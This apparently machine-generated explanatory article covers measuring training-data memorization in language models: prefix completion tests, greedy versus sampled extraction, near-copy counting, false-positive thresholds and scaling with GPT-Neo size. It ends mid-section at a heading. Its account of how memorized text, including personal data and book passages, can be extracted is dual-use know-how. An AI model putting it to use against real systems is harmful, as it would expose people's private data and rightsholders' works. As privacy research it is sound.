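# Discoverable memorization in language models: the prefix completion test, alignment and model size

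## How the prefix completion test works

Discoverable memorization is a language model's ability to reproduce a passage from its training data word for word when given the passage's opening. Researchers measure it with a prefix completion test. They take a passage from the training data, give the model the first part (the prefix), and check whether the output matches the rest (the suffix) exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, describe this as the standard metric, both in research and in the reports developers publish with new models.

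Word-for-word recall matters mainly for privacy and copyright. Training data comes largely from the web, and *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) lists personal details, passwords and access keys among the things a model may memorize from it and later output. For copyright, Cooper and colleagues distinguish the copy a model may output from the copy that may exist in its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If the weights encode most of a novel, a court could treat the model itself as an infringing copy, even if no user ever sees the text, and US law allows courts to order infringing material destroyed.

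### Tokens, decoding and the chat template

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. To write text, the software that runs the model picks a next token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each pick becomes part of the input for all later ones, so one odd choice can change all the text after it.

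Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Most memorization studies use it, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. Many commercial services instead draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which sometimes produces a suffix that greedy decoding misses.

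A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Developers turn it into an aligned model by training it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a software library that runs language models, explains that a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens. The sequence differs because a chat template wraps the user's message in marker tokens, typically one that opens the user's turn, one that closes it, and one that opens the assistant's turn.

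When a person types a prefix into a chat window, the chat template adds the assistant's marker after it, and the probable continuation from there is a reply. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that this format, apart from any refusal, stopped the plain continuation prompts that had worked on base models from working. Someone who has downloaded a model can leave the template out, but a user of a commercial chatbot usually can't. The test therefore suits base models best, and Cooper and colleagues confined their study of books to models that simply continue a text.

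### One definition, two names

The definition that most later work builds on comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. Take a model *f* and a string *s*. Carlini and colleagues call *s* "extractable with *k* tokens of context" if at least one string *p* of that length meets both of these conditions:

- *p* followed by *s* occurs in the training data of *f*, and
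- *f* produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding.

In their example, the training set contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789" under greedy decoding, the number is extractable with four words of context.

The definition requires *p* to be text that precedes *s* in the training data. This excludes prompts such as "repeat the following sentence", because a capable model can repeat any sentence it is given. Because the definition requires only that "at least one" prefix work, it can count more text as memorized than the usual test does. A sentence that occurs in many documents has many true prefixes, but a tester normally tries only the one from the sampled passage. Carlini and colleagues chose this definition largely because it is practical. Some alternatives require training hundreds or thousands of models, to compare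 those trained on a passage with those that were not.

The word "extractable" suggests that an outsider could extract the text, but the outsider would need the exact prefix from the training data. Nasr and colleagues therefore renamed the property "discoverable memorization" and kept "extractable" for a different one. They call a training example extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Older papers use the old term. For example, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) uses "k-extractible" for what is now called discoverable memorization with a prefix of *k* tokens.

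Nasr and colleagues also checked how far the two properties overlap. They took 16,647 sequences that already had prefix completion results from a model with 6 billion parameters (the model's weights, whose number is the usual measure of its size). Then they attacked the same model without using the training data. They prompted it with five-token snippets from Wikipedia, collected several hundred billion tokens of output, and searched the output for the sequences.

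| | Found by the attack | Not found by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Found by prefix completion | 1,799 | 3,211 |
| Not found by prefix completion | 618 | 11,019 |

The attack recovered a little over a third of the sequences that prefix completion had found. That fits the usual reading of discoverable memorization as an upper bound on what an attacker could extract, since the tester has the best prompts. The bound isn't strict, though, because the attack also recovered 618 sequences that the model had failed to complete from their own true prefixes. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused these failures.

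### From a passage to a rate

The procedure itself is short.

1. Draw a sample of passages from the training data. Testing all of it costs too much: Carlini and colleagues estimated more than 30 years of work for one graphics processor, for a 6-billion-parameter model and an 800-gigabyte dataset.
2. Cut each passage at a fixed token. What comes before the cut is the prefix, and a fixed number of tokens after it form the suffix.
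3. Give the model the prefix and nothing else, and decode greedily until the output is as long as the suffix.
4. Compare the output with the suffix, token by token. If every token matches, the passage counts as memorized. If even one differs, it does not.
5. Divide the number of memorized passages by the number tested. This share is the memorization rate.

A model passes the test on a passage if it does not reproduce the suffix.

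Here is an invented passage in which, for simplicity, every word is one token: "The ferry to Harrow Island leaves the north pier at six each morning and the last boat returns at nine." A tester cuts it after the tenth word, so the prefix is "The ferry to Harrow Island leaves the north pier at" and the suffix is the remaining ten words. Different models might give the following four outputs.

| Output | Tokens in the right place | Verdict |
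|---|---|---|
| six each morning and the last boat returns at nine | 10 of 10 | memorized |
| six each morning and the last boat returns at ten | 9 of 10 | not memorized |
| six o'clock each morning and the last boat returns at | 1 of 10 | not memorized |
| noon on weekdays from April until the end of October | 0 of 10 | not memorized |

The output that ends in "ten" is a near miss, but it fails the test just as the invented timetable in the bottom row does. It is hard to see where a model could have got those nine words except from the passage or a copy of it. The output with "o'clock" has even fewer matching tokens, because the extra word shifts every word after it out of position.

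Biderman and colleagues keep some of this information by recording a memorization score, the fraction of suffix tokens that the model reproduces in the correct position. The near miss would score 0.9. They still count a sequence as memorized only if it scores 1, so recording the score does not change the memorization rate.

Near misses happen with real passages too. Hayes and colleagues show one in which Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, was tested on a 50-token suffix. The model's top choice was correct for the first 36 tokens, but at the 37th the true token ranked second. Greedy decoding took the top-ranked token, and the output drifted away from the passage from there. If it had taken the true token at that step, the model's top choice would have been correct for all the remaining tokens.

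Whether it is reasonable to require an exact match depends on the text. A phone number with one wrong digit does not expose its owner, but a page of a novel with one changed comma is still a copy of the page. Some developers therefore count approximate matches as well. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports both rates, and the approximate rate was roughly 24 times the exact rate on average. Exact matching has the advantage that nobody has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match.

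### How long the prefix and the suffix should be

Carlini and colleagues held the suffix at 50 tokens and varied the prefix from 50 to 450. Biderman and colleagues used 32 tokens for each, partly to save computation, taking these from the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) used the same lengths in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. Google's developers use 50 tokens for each, for example in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), with more than 700,000 training documents, and in *VaultGemma* (2025), with about a million samples. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) kept the suffix at 32 tokens and tried prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*

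More passages count as memorized when the prefix is longer, because the model has more context to predict from. Lengthening the suffix has the opposite effect, since the model must reproduce more tokens without an error. Rates measured with 32-token prefixes and suffixes are therefore not directly comparable to rates measured with 50-token ones, even for the same model and data, and comparisons across studies have to account for the difference in lengths.

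The suffix also has to be long enough for a match to be evidence of memorization. A model can complete "thank you for your" correctly without having memorized any letter containing it. Suppose a text is much more predictable than most prose, so that the model's top choice is right 90% of the time at each step, and suppose the errors are independent. The model would then complete 10 tokens without error about 35% of the time, 32 tokens about 3% of the time, and 50 tokens about 0.5% of the time.

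In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens averaged 127 characters or 25 words, which is longer than a typical English sentence. Nasr and colleagues chose the same length by a different method. They took news articles published after the largest training set they used was created, and looked for text that also appeared in that training set. Apart from direct quotations, no match was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. By this measure, a 32-token suffix is also long enough, but by a smaller margin.

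The most direct check on whether the test measures memorization comes from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended, which the model should not have been able to memorize. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second rate came from a single passage that turned out not to be new text.

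This protection does not extend to text that follows an obvious pattern. As a control, Carlini and colleagues ran their passages through GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different dataset. These models still completed about 6% of the passages. Most of these were number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens, or stock phrases. A model can continue a list that counts upward without having memorized it, so 50 correct tokens of such a list are not evidence of memorization.

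### Two ways to draw the sample

The simplest design draws passages uniformly at random. Such a sample can estimate how much of the training data a model has memorized overall, but it is a poor guide to the effect of repetition. Passages vary enormously in duplication count, the number of times they occur in the training data, and few have high counts. Carlini and colleagues point out that 50,000 uniform draws cover at most 0.02% of their dataset and will hardly ever include the most repeated passages.

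They therefore drew another sample, balanced by duplication count. They sorted passages into bins by how often each one occurs (one bin holds passages that occur 6 to 8 times, another those that occur 724 to 861 times) and took 1,000 passages from each bin for every passage length they tested. Each bin then has enough passages to give a reliable rate, and a tester can plot how the rate changes with repetition, but the overall average no longer describes the training data.

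Two tests of the same model can give very different memorization rates, both correct, if they sample passages differently. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 passages drawn uniformly from a dataset occur once, and the other occurs hundreds of times. A model reproduces 0.1% of the single passages and half of the repeated ones. In a uniform sample of 50,000, the tester would find about 75 memorized passages, a rate of 0.15%. In a sample of the same size with equal numbers of both kinds, the rate would be about 25%.

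Developers' reports do not always fit either design. The samples in *VaultGemma* are "distributed uniformly across different corpora", which may mean equal numbers from each source. If so, small sources count as much as large ones, and the resulting rate is not quite an estimate for the training data as a whole.

### Why the test needs the training data

A tester needs the training data to get a true prefix and the true suffix to compare with the model's output. Counting duplicates also requires a searchable index of the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues say this is why most studies stay with a single model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way. They were able to assemble six families with known training data, 20 models in all. For most commercial models, only the developer can run the test properly, and outsiders have to trust its sampling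 and matching.

A partial solution is to test texts known from other sources to be in the training data. Cooper and colleagues did this in their study of books, using Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. When researchers don't know whether a text was in the training data, a successful completion of a long and distinctive passage is still informative, but they can learn very little from a failure, because the model may have seen the passage without memorizing it or may never have seen it.

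A failed completion shows only that one prompt, under one decoding rule, did not produce the suffix. Even with full access to the training data, the tester cannot tell from this whether the text is absent from the model or whether another prompt could still retrieve it. It is also unclear whether the memorization rate rises with model size or depends more on what the developer trained the model on, and how. Carlini and colleagues concluded that memorization would probably get worse as models grow unless developers took active steps against it, but Google's later reports show lower rates for newer models than for older ones.

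## Checks on the test: what it misses and what it wrongly counts

The prefix completion test can miss a passage that a model has memorized, and it can count one that the model would have completed without memorizing it because the text was easy to predict. Most papers on the test examine only one of these errors, which is partly why some conclude that it undercounts memorization and others that it overcounts.

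### Suffixes that greedy decoding misses

Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at each step, so it does not always find the most probable suffix. In the ferry passage, the true suffix is "six each morning and the last boat returns at nine". Suppose a model gives "noon" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and "six" a probability of 0.4. After "six", each of the nine remaining true words has a probability of 0.98. After "noon", many sentences are possible, and the most probable word at each step has a probability of only 0.6. The true suffix then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.98⁹, or about 0.33, while the sentence that starts with "noon" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6⁹, or about 0.005. Greedy decoding still picks "noon", and the test records a failure, although sampling from the model would produce the exact suffix about one time in three.

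The Pythia 12B passage described earlier, where the 37th true token ranked second, is a real example of this. Hayes and colleagues calculated that random sampling would produce the passage's whole 50-token suffix 16.2% of the time, or about once in six tries. The suffix was more probable than the text greedy decoding produced.

They built a measure on this calculation, called probabilistic extraction. Let *q* be the probability that one sample reproduces the suffix exactly. One sample fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent samples all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A passage is "(*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable" if this chance is at least *p*, which means that

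*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*).

If each sample has a probability *q* = 0.05 of success, ten samples give a 40% chance of at least one success. Raising that chance to 90% takes 45 samples, since log 0.1 / log 0.95 = 44.9.

The tester can compute *q* without sampling by running the model once over the prefix and the true suffix, then multiplying the probabilities of the true suffix tokens. This takes no more computation than the greedy test. Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates matched the formula.

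The comparison between greedy decoding and repeated sampling used 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, which is part of the Pile, a public collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes with the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 3.07% with the 12-billion-parameter model. Sampling with no limit on attempts would raise these rates to 9.04% and 16.07%. They would go no higher because sampling drew only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a suffix with even one token outside that group had a probability of zero.

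These maximums count suffixes that might take millions of samples to appear, so they are a poor guide to what a user would see. With few samples, the greedy rate can be too high. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the probabilistic rate reaches the greedy rate only after about 17 samples if the tester requires a 50% chance of success, and after about 169 if the tester requires 99.9%. Many suffixes that greedy decoding reproduces every time are therefore only moderately likely to appear in a single random sample.

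The choice of method can change which model appears to memorize more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size also trained on the Pile, but GPT-Neo 1.3B had the higher rate under the probabilistic measure at every number of samples.

Greedy decoding also affects the comparison between model sizes. Hayes and colleagues conclude that it underestimates memorization more in larger models. This is true in percentage points, since the gap between the greedy rate and the maximum is 13 points for the 12-billion-parameter model and 7.7 for the 2.8-billion one. In relative terms, the underestimate is greater for the smaller model, whose maximum is about seven times its greedy rate, compared with about five times for the larger model. The larger model memorizes more by either measure, 2.4 times as much under greedy decoding and 1.8 times as much at the maximum.

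Carlini and colleagues concluded earlier that the decoding method made little difference, which seems to conflict with these results, but both methods they compared return a single output. They replaced greedy decoding with beam search, which keeps many partial outputs at each step (100 in their experiment) and finally returns the most probable complete one. The memorization rate rose by just under 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at most. Beam search recovers a suffix only if no other text it finds is more probable, as in the ferry example. Both methods will usually return some other text instead of a suffix with *q* = 0.05, but 45 samples would still probably extract it.

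### Near copies and alternative continuations

Probabilistic extraction still requires every token to match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. For one prefix, Llama 1 13B's greedy output is a slightly altered version of the true suffix, with a probability of 0.148. The exact suffix has a probability of 0.143, and another altered version has 0.067. A greedy test with exact matching therefore misses the passage. Probabilistic extraction counts only the exact text, which the model produces about one time in seven, but the model produces a recognizable copy, counting all three versions, more than one time in three.

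Adding up the probabilities of all the near copies is hard because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix gives more than a trillion possible texts. Estimating a total probability of 0.001 by sampling would take around 100,000 samples for each passage. Cooper and colleagues instead use a version of beam search that collects the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the suffix. This takes about as much computation as 20 samples. The total is a lower bound, because the search may miss some near copies.

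Of the Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data, 1.42% counted as extractable with exact matching and 2.57% when near copies counted too. Some passages had an exact-match probability of zero but a near-copy probability above 0.85. A greedy test therefore undercounts memorized passages for two reasons, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also points out: sampling finds passages that greedy decoding misses, and many of the remaining failures are near copies.

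A model can also fail the test by reproducing training text from a different document. If the same prefix occurs in several documents that continue differently, the test compares the output with only one of those continuations. Carlini and colleagues tried counting an output as memorized if the prefix and output together occurred anywhere in the training data. For passages with a duplication count of 100, this raised the rate from 15.8% to 32.6%, so the ordinary test had missed more than half of the memorized outputs. They used this only as a side experiment because searching the whole dataset for every output takes a lot of computation.

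### Longer prefixes and added context

Prefix length had the largest effect of any change to the test itself that Carlini and colleagues found. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. These percentages come from the sample balanced by duplication count, but they still show that a test with the short prefix would miss about half of the passages the model could complete with the long one.

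Some memorized text appears only when the model is given a long prefix. This is partly reassuring for privacy, since an attacker who needs 450 exact tokens to get the next 50 must already have most of the document. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a service could reduce the risk by limiting prompt length. But audits such as Google's use 50-token prefixes, so they can miss text that only a longer prefix would extract.

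The test also normally gives the model only the prefix. Deployed systems often put instructions or retrieved documents in front of a user's text, and some earlier work suggested that retrieved documents reduce leakage. Satvaty and colleagues checked this on about 50,000 passages of web text from the Pile. They calculated the probability of each 32-token suffix given the prefix alone, the prefix preceded by a related document, and the prefix preceded by an unrelated one. All the models were aligned, but Satvaty and colleagues left out the chat template, and using one substantially lowers the measured rate.

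The table shows how many passages counted as extractable at the shortest and longest prefixes. "Overlap" is the number of passages extractable in both of the first two conditions divided by the number extractable in at least one.

| Model | Prefix length | Prefix alone | Related document | Unrelated document | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 106 | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 665 | 91% |
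| OLMo 2 7B | 32 tokens | 87 | 74 | 80 | 68% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 tokens | 582 | 592 | 580 | 91% |
| Falcon 7B | 32 tokens | 44 | 44 | 44 | 73% |
| Falcon 7B | 128 tokens | 571 | 567 | 568 | 95% |

With short prefixes, putting a related document before the prefix lowered the number of extractable passages for Llama and OLMo. With long prefixes, the counts hardly changed, though they rose slightly for these two models. Falcon's count at 32 tokens stayed about the same, but about seven passages dropped out and seven others replaced them, an overlap of 73%. Most such changes involved passages close to the threshold. Passages with a much higher probability almost always stayed extractable, whatever came before them.

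The change for a single passage can still be very large. Given the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama assigned the next lines a probability of about one in 1.7 billion. When retrieved text placed before the opening included a question about the Latin word for someone who loves silence, the probability rose to about one in 6,700, which an auditor who tested the prefix alone would have missed.

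The prefix completion test assumes that a model writes text from left to right, so some models need a different test. A diffusion language model starts with some tokens hidden and fills them in over several steps, in an order that can vary. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) let the tester hide any set of tokens and measure how likely the model is to restore all of them exactly in *n* attempts. The usual test is the special case where the hidden tokens are the suffix. Because the order is random, they average over several runs to estimate the probability. The memorization rate depends on the number of steps as well as on the passages, because exact recovery is more likely when the model fills in fewer tokens per step and can use each correct token to predict the next ones.

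### Why the test is not an upper bound

In the earlier comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the test for discoverable memorization missed 618 of the 2,417 sequences that their attack recovered, or about a quarter. Discoverable memorization is therefore not a strict upper bound on what an attacker could extract.

The results of Hayes and colleagues make it plausible that greedy decoding caused these failures, but the prompt may also have contributed. An attack that generates hundreds of billions of tokens will sometimes reach a passage through text quite different from its true prefix, and the Keats example shows that other text can greatly raise a suffix's probability.

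Nasr and colleagues consider the test a useful and "reasonably tight" guide to what an attacker can extract. That seems fair for this sample, where the test caught 89% of the sequences that either method found. But 30% of the sequences in the sample passed the test, compared with roughly 1% in ordinary surveys of training data, so there is no reason to expect the same 89% elsewhere. The result suggests that the test is an estimate that can miss extractable sequences, and that a low rate is weaker evidence of safety than the term "upper bound" implies.

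### Text that a model can predict

Every change to the test that finds more memorization also makes it easier to count text that the model merely predicted. With enough samples, a model will produce almost any ordinary sentence. Hayes and colleagues tested for this effect with 10,000 emails from a different collection, which the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had not seen. Even when a 10% chance of success was enough to count an email as extractable, almost none of the unseen emails qualified until the number of samples passed 50,000, which corresponds to a *q* of about two in a million. Almost all the suffixes with a higher *q* were training text.

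Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of check into a rule in their study of older and newer Wikipedia entries. They score passages that can't have been in the model's training data, then set the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate. With 5,000 of these unseen passages and a rate of 0.1%, a training passage counts as memorized only if its suffix is more probable than the fifth most probable unseen suffix. This works as long as the two sets of passages differ only in whether the model was trained on them.

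The thresholds depend heavily on suffix length. A passage needed a probability of 0.95 to count as memorized with a 10-token suffix, but only about nine in a million with a 50-token suffix, because unseen text almost never reached even that probability. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting the expected false positives, OLMo 2 32B had memorized 1.06% of the passages when tested with the short suffixes and 2.64% with the long ones. The raw counts had shown far more memorization for the short suffixes.

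The same experiment may be the clearest evidence that greedy decoding misses memorization. On the same 5,000 training passages with 50-token suffixes, greedy decoding found only 0.74%. The 2.64% already allows for chance, so counting predictable text can't explain most of the difference.

A very low threshold counts suffixes that few people will ever see in a model's output, although even a probability of one in a hundred thousand can be good evidence of memorization. The gap between what a model has memorized and what it is likely to output is especially large for books. At this threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it clears the threshold and would also appear within a realistic number of attempts.

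Comparison with unseen text also rules out prompts such as "repeat after me", which Carlini and colleagues excluded by definition. Given such a prompt, an aligned version of OLMo 2 32B repeated training and non-training text equally well, so the threshold would be too high for any text to pass.

Satvaty and colleagues based their threshold on the number of samples an attacker might draw, not on unseen text. It comes to about one in nine million for a 32-token suffix, far lower than the thresholds above even though the suffix is shorter. Some of the passages in their table may therefore be predictable rather than memorized. One example is a forum post about a computer game, which they list as a passage that Falcon could complete only with added context. The post repeats itself, so the prefix already contains the whole suffix, and the model could have copied it from there.

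Predictable text can also distort comparisons within a single study. Carlini and colleagues found that T5 models, which fill in missing words, memorized a larger share of the passages repeated 138 to 158 times than of those repeated 159 to 196 times. Most of the passages in the first group were mainly blank space. A reader who didn't know this might have concluded that more repetition sometimes reduces memorization.

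### Passages deleted from the training data

A more direct check is to delete the passages that a model completes, train a new model without them, and see whether it completes them anyway. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text and tested it on the opening of every document, using a 25-token prefix and a 25-token suffix. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these sequences. The retrained models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences, even though their training data no longer contained them in that exact form.

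That figure makes the test look worse than it is, because the filter deleted only exact 50-token copies. A copy with one different comma stayed in the training data. When Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a few of the sequences the model still completed, they found near-duplicates of every one. They then tried a much stricter filter that deleted any 50-token stretch sharing five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. The share still completed fell to about 1%, and more of what remained followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, also found many software licenses and other boilerplate among the completed texts. Such text often circulates in many slightly different versions.

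The short suffixes probably contributed as well. If the model's top choice is right 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, it would complete 25 tokens without an error about 7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for 50 tokens.

Cooper and colleagues object that a passage with a near-duplicate in the training data is not really absent from it, so a model's ability to complete the passage doesn't make extraction unreliable as evidence of memorization. Liu and colleagues partly agree. They say the surviving sequences are either members of the training set under a looser definition or too simple to be good evidence, and they blame definitions that rely on exact overlap.

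A successful completion could mislead a publisher who wants to know whether a developer used one particular web page, because the model may have learned the text from a copy elsewhere. This doesn't matter if the test is only meant to show whether the model can output the text. Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could train a model to recite a text without giving it an exact copy. They trained models further on many corrupted copies of a recent article or post, replacing tokens at random so that no long stretch of the original survived. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then recite a text when about half of the tokens in each copy had been replaced. Deleting exact matches of a text from a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can't reproduce it.

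### Suffixes that are probable after any prefix

Retraining is too expensive for most models. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper check that compares two probabilities from the same model:

P(suffix | prefix) / P(suffix).

Tiwari and colleagues divide the probability of the suffix after its true prefix by its average probability after 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data. In their example, the prefix is "The murder was committed by" and the suffix is "John Doe". A model may give the name a high probability only because it is a common placeholder. If the probability is 0.2 after the true prefix and 0.1 on average after the random ones, the ratio is 2, and the true prefix adds very little information. If the average is 0.0001, the ratio is 2,000. A passage counts as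 memorized only if the suffix is probable enough after its true prefix and the ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set for each model using text known to be easy to predict.

With the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. Failure rates were highest for four-token names of people, places and organizations, for which high probabilities are least surprising. "Saginaw Bay", at the end of a phrase about one of its tributaries, scored only 2.9, while "South Atlantic Sea Zone" in a fragment of code scored 4,052. More surprisingly, about 40% also failed in a set of sequences with 50-token suffixes, each of which occurs only once in the Pile.

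This last result is hard to reconcile with the Wikipedia comparison, where 50-token suffixes produced almost no false positives, but the two checks measure different things. Unseen passages show whether a model could have completed the text without training on it, while the ratio shows whether the suffix depends on this particular prefix. If a model has memorized a license so well that it tends to produce it after many different prompts, the license will have a high average probability but a low ratio, so it would fail the prior-aware test. A sequence that occurs only once can fail for the same reason if its suffix also appears after other prefixes.

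Tiwari and colleagues validated the ratio against counterfactual memorization, which compares models trained with and without a passage. The correlation was 0.71 for 50 passages and a small GPT-2 model. But when they removed a passage, they left in every other occurrence of the suffix, so the experiment also measured the link between a prefix and its suffix. They add that training on a passage can raise both probabilities and so compress the ratio. The 55% to 90% range is better read as the share of suffixes that don't depend on their prefix than as the share that the model never memorized.

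Tiwari and colleagues found that as models grew, more passages passed the first condition and more passed both, but the share of the first group that also passed the second generally fell. They take this to mean that larger models complete more text by generalizing from common or similar material, and they cite Liu and colleagues in support. In the retraining experiment, however, the share of deleted sequences that the new models could still complete stayed roughly the same from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Predictable text may explain part of the increase in completions with model size, but the number of memorized passages also rises on the prior-aware measure.

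## Surveys of training data within one model family

Before 2022 there was little direct evidence that larger models memorize more. An attack on GPT-2 had recovered about 600 memorized passages from 40 gigabytes of training text, and an early comparison between sizes of GPT-2 used fewer than 30 web addresses. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues collected about a million completions from models with public training data and found that memorization rose steadily with model size. Researchers still treat this as the standard result. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), a paper on suppressing memorization by removing parts of a model, cites it as a reason to test models of several sizes.

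### GPT-Neo from 125 million to 6 billion parameters

The four GPT-Neo models, all trained on the Pile, have 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues tested each model on their sample balanced by duplication count, which had about 50,000 passages at each of ten lengths, or roughly 500,000 in total. They averaged each model's memorization rate over all the lengths and plotted it against the logarithm of the model's size. The four points lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 99.8% (100% would be a perfect fit). Each tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the memorization rate.

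On this log-linear trend, multiplying model size by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Doubling the size adds 19 × log₁₀ 2, or about 5.7 points, whether the model grows from 100 million parameters to 200 million or from 3 billion to 6 billion. The largest GPT-Neo model is 48 times the size of the smallest, so the trend implies a difference of 19 × log₁₀ 48, or about 32 points.

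The line can't continue forever. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed about 40% of the passages, and a line through that point with the same slope reaches zero at about 10 million parameters and 100% at about 1.9 trillion. The real ceiling must be lower than 100%, because some prefixes have several continuations in the training data and greedy decoding can produce only one of them. Four models of up to 6 billion parameters are not enough to show where the curve flattens.

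Memorization shows no sign of flattening within that range. In a separate count, the four models memorized 4,812, 10,391, 12,148 and 14,792 passages. The count rose by about 5,500 passages per tenfold increase in size in each of the first two steps and 7,600 in the last.

### What the GPT-2 control rules out

Larger models are better at predicting text in general, so they might complete more passages without having memorized more of them. Carlini and colleagues tested for this with the GPT-2 control described earlier, since GPT-2 comes in similar sizes but was not trained on the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its rate did not grow with model size as GPT-Neo's did.

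The control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that general skill at prediction explains the trend, because GPT-2 did not improve in the same way. One of the passages that only the largest GPT-Neo model memorized comes from a web page of quotations. Given a prefix that ends partway through a saying about how people receive new ideas, all three models produced text that would suit such a page, but only the 6-billion-parameter model's output matched it. That model finished the saying, credited it to William James, and went on to the next quotation. The 2.7-billion-parameter model began correctly, then invented a different ending and credited George Bernard Shaw. The smallest model repeated a phrase about "a man of principle" until it ran out of tokens.

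The control does not rule out the possibility that similar text in the training data helped GPT-Neo complete the passages. The Pile includes books and a lot of source code, so it contains many near-copies of some passages that may not appear in GPT-2's training data in any form. Those near-copies could account for some of the 34-point gap, and larger models may be better at using them. The falling share of prefix-dependent completions that Tiwari and colleagues reported fits this explanation. But they warn that their ratio is harder to interpret in small models, so the shares at different sizes are not strictly comparable.

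The control could also err in the other direction. A common software license is probably in both datasets, so part of GPT-2's 6% may be text that GPT-2 itself memorized.

### How much the result depends on the sample

The 19 points come from a sample made up largely of repeated text. Carlini and colleagues also drew 100,000 passages uniformly from the Pile, at lengths of 100 to 1,000 tokens, and again asked the models for the last 50 tokens of each. For the longest passages, which provided 950 tokens of context, the smallest GPT-Neo model completed 4% and the largest 7%. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, completed 2%.

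Larger models still memorize more in the uniform sample, but the smallest and largest differ by 3 percentage points instead of about 32. The two samples are closer in relative terms. The largest model's rate is about 1.75 times the smallest's in the uniform sample, and the fitted line implies about 2.5 times in the balanced one. Subtracting GPT-2 XL's 2% from both uniform-sample rates, as a rough allowance for predictable text, leaves 2% and 5%. That ratio is also 2.5, but the match may be luck because the numbers are small and rounded.

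The 7% figure doesn't measure how much of the Pile the model would reproduce in ordinary use, because few prompts contain 950 exact tokens of a training document. The long context also makes prediction easier for a model that never saw the document. GPT-2 XL did nearly twice as well on the 1,000-token passages as on the 100-token ones. Carlini and colleagues cautiously concluded that at least 1% of the Pile is text that the largest GPT-Neo model can reproduce and GPT-2 XL can't.

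The balanced sample is the better guide to memorization of a license or a famous poem, which may occur hundreds of times in the training data. For a private email that occurs once, the uniform sample is more relevant, and in that sample model size makes a difference of only a few points.

### T5 and models trained on deduplicated data

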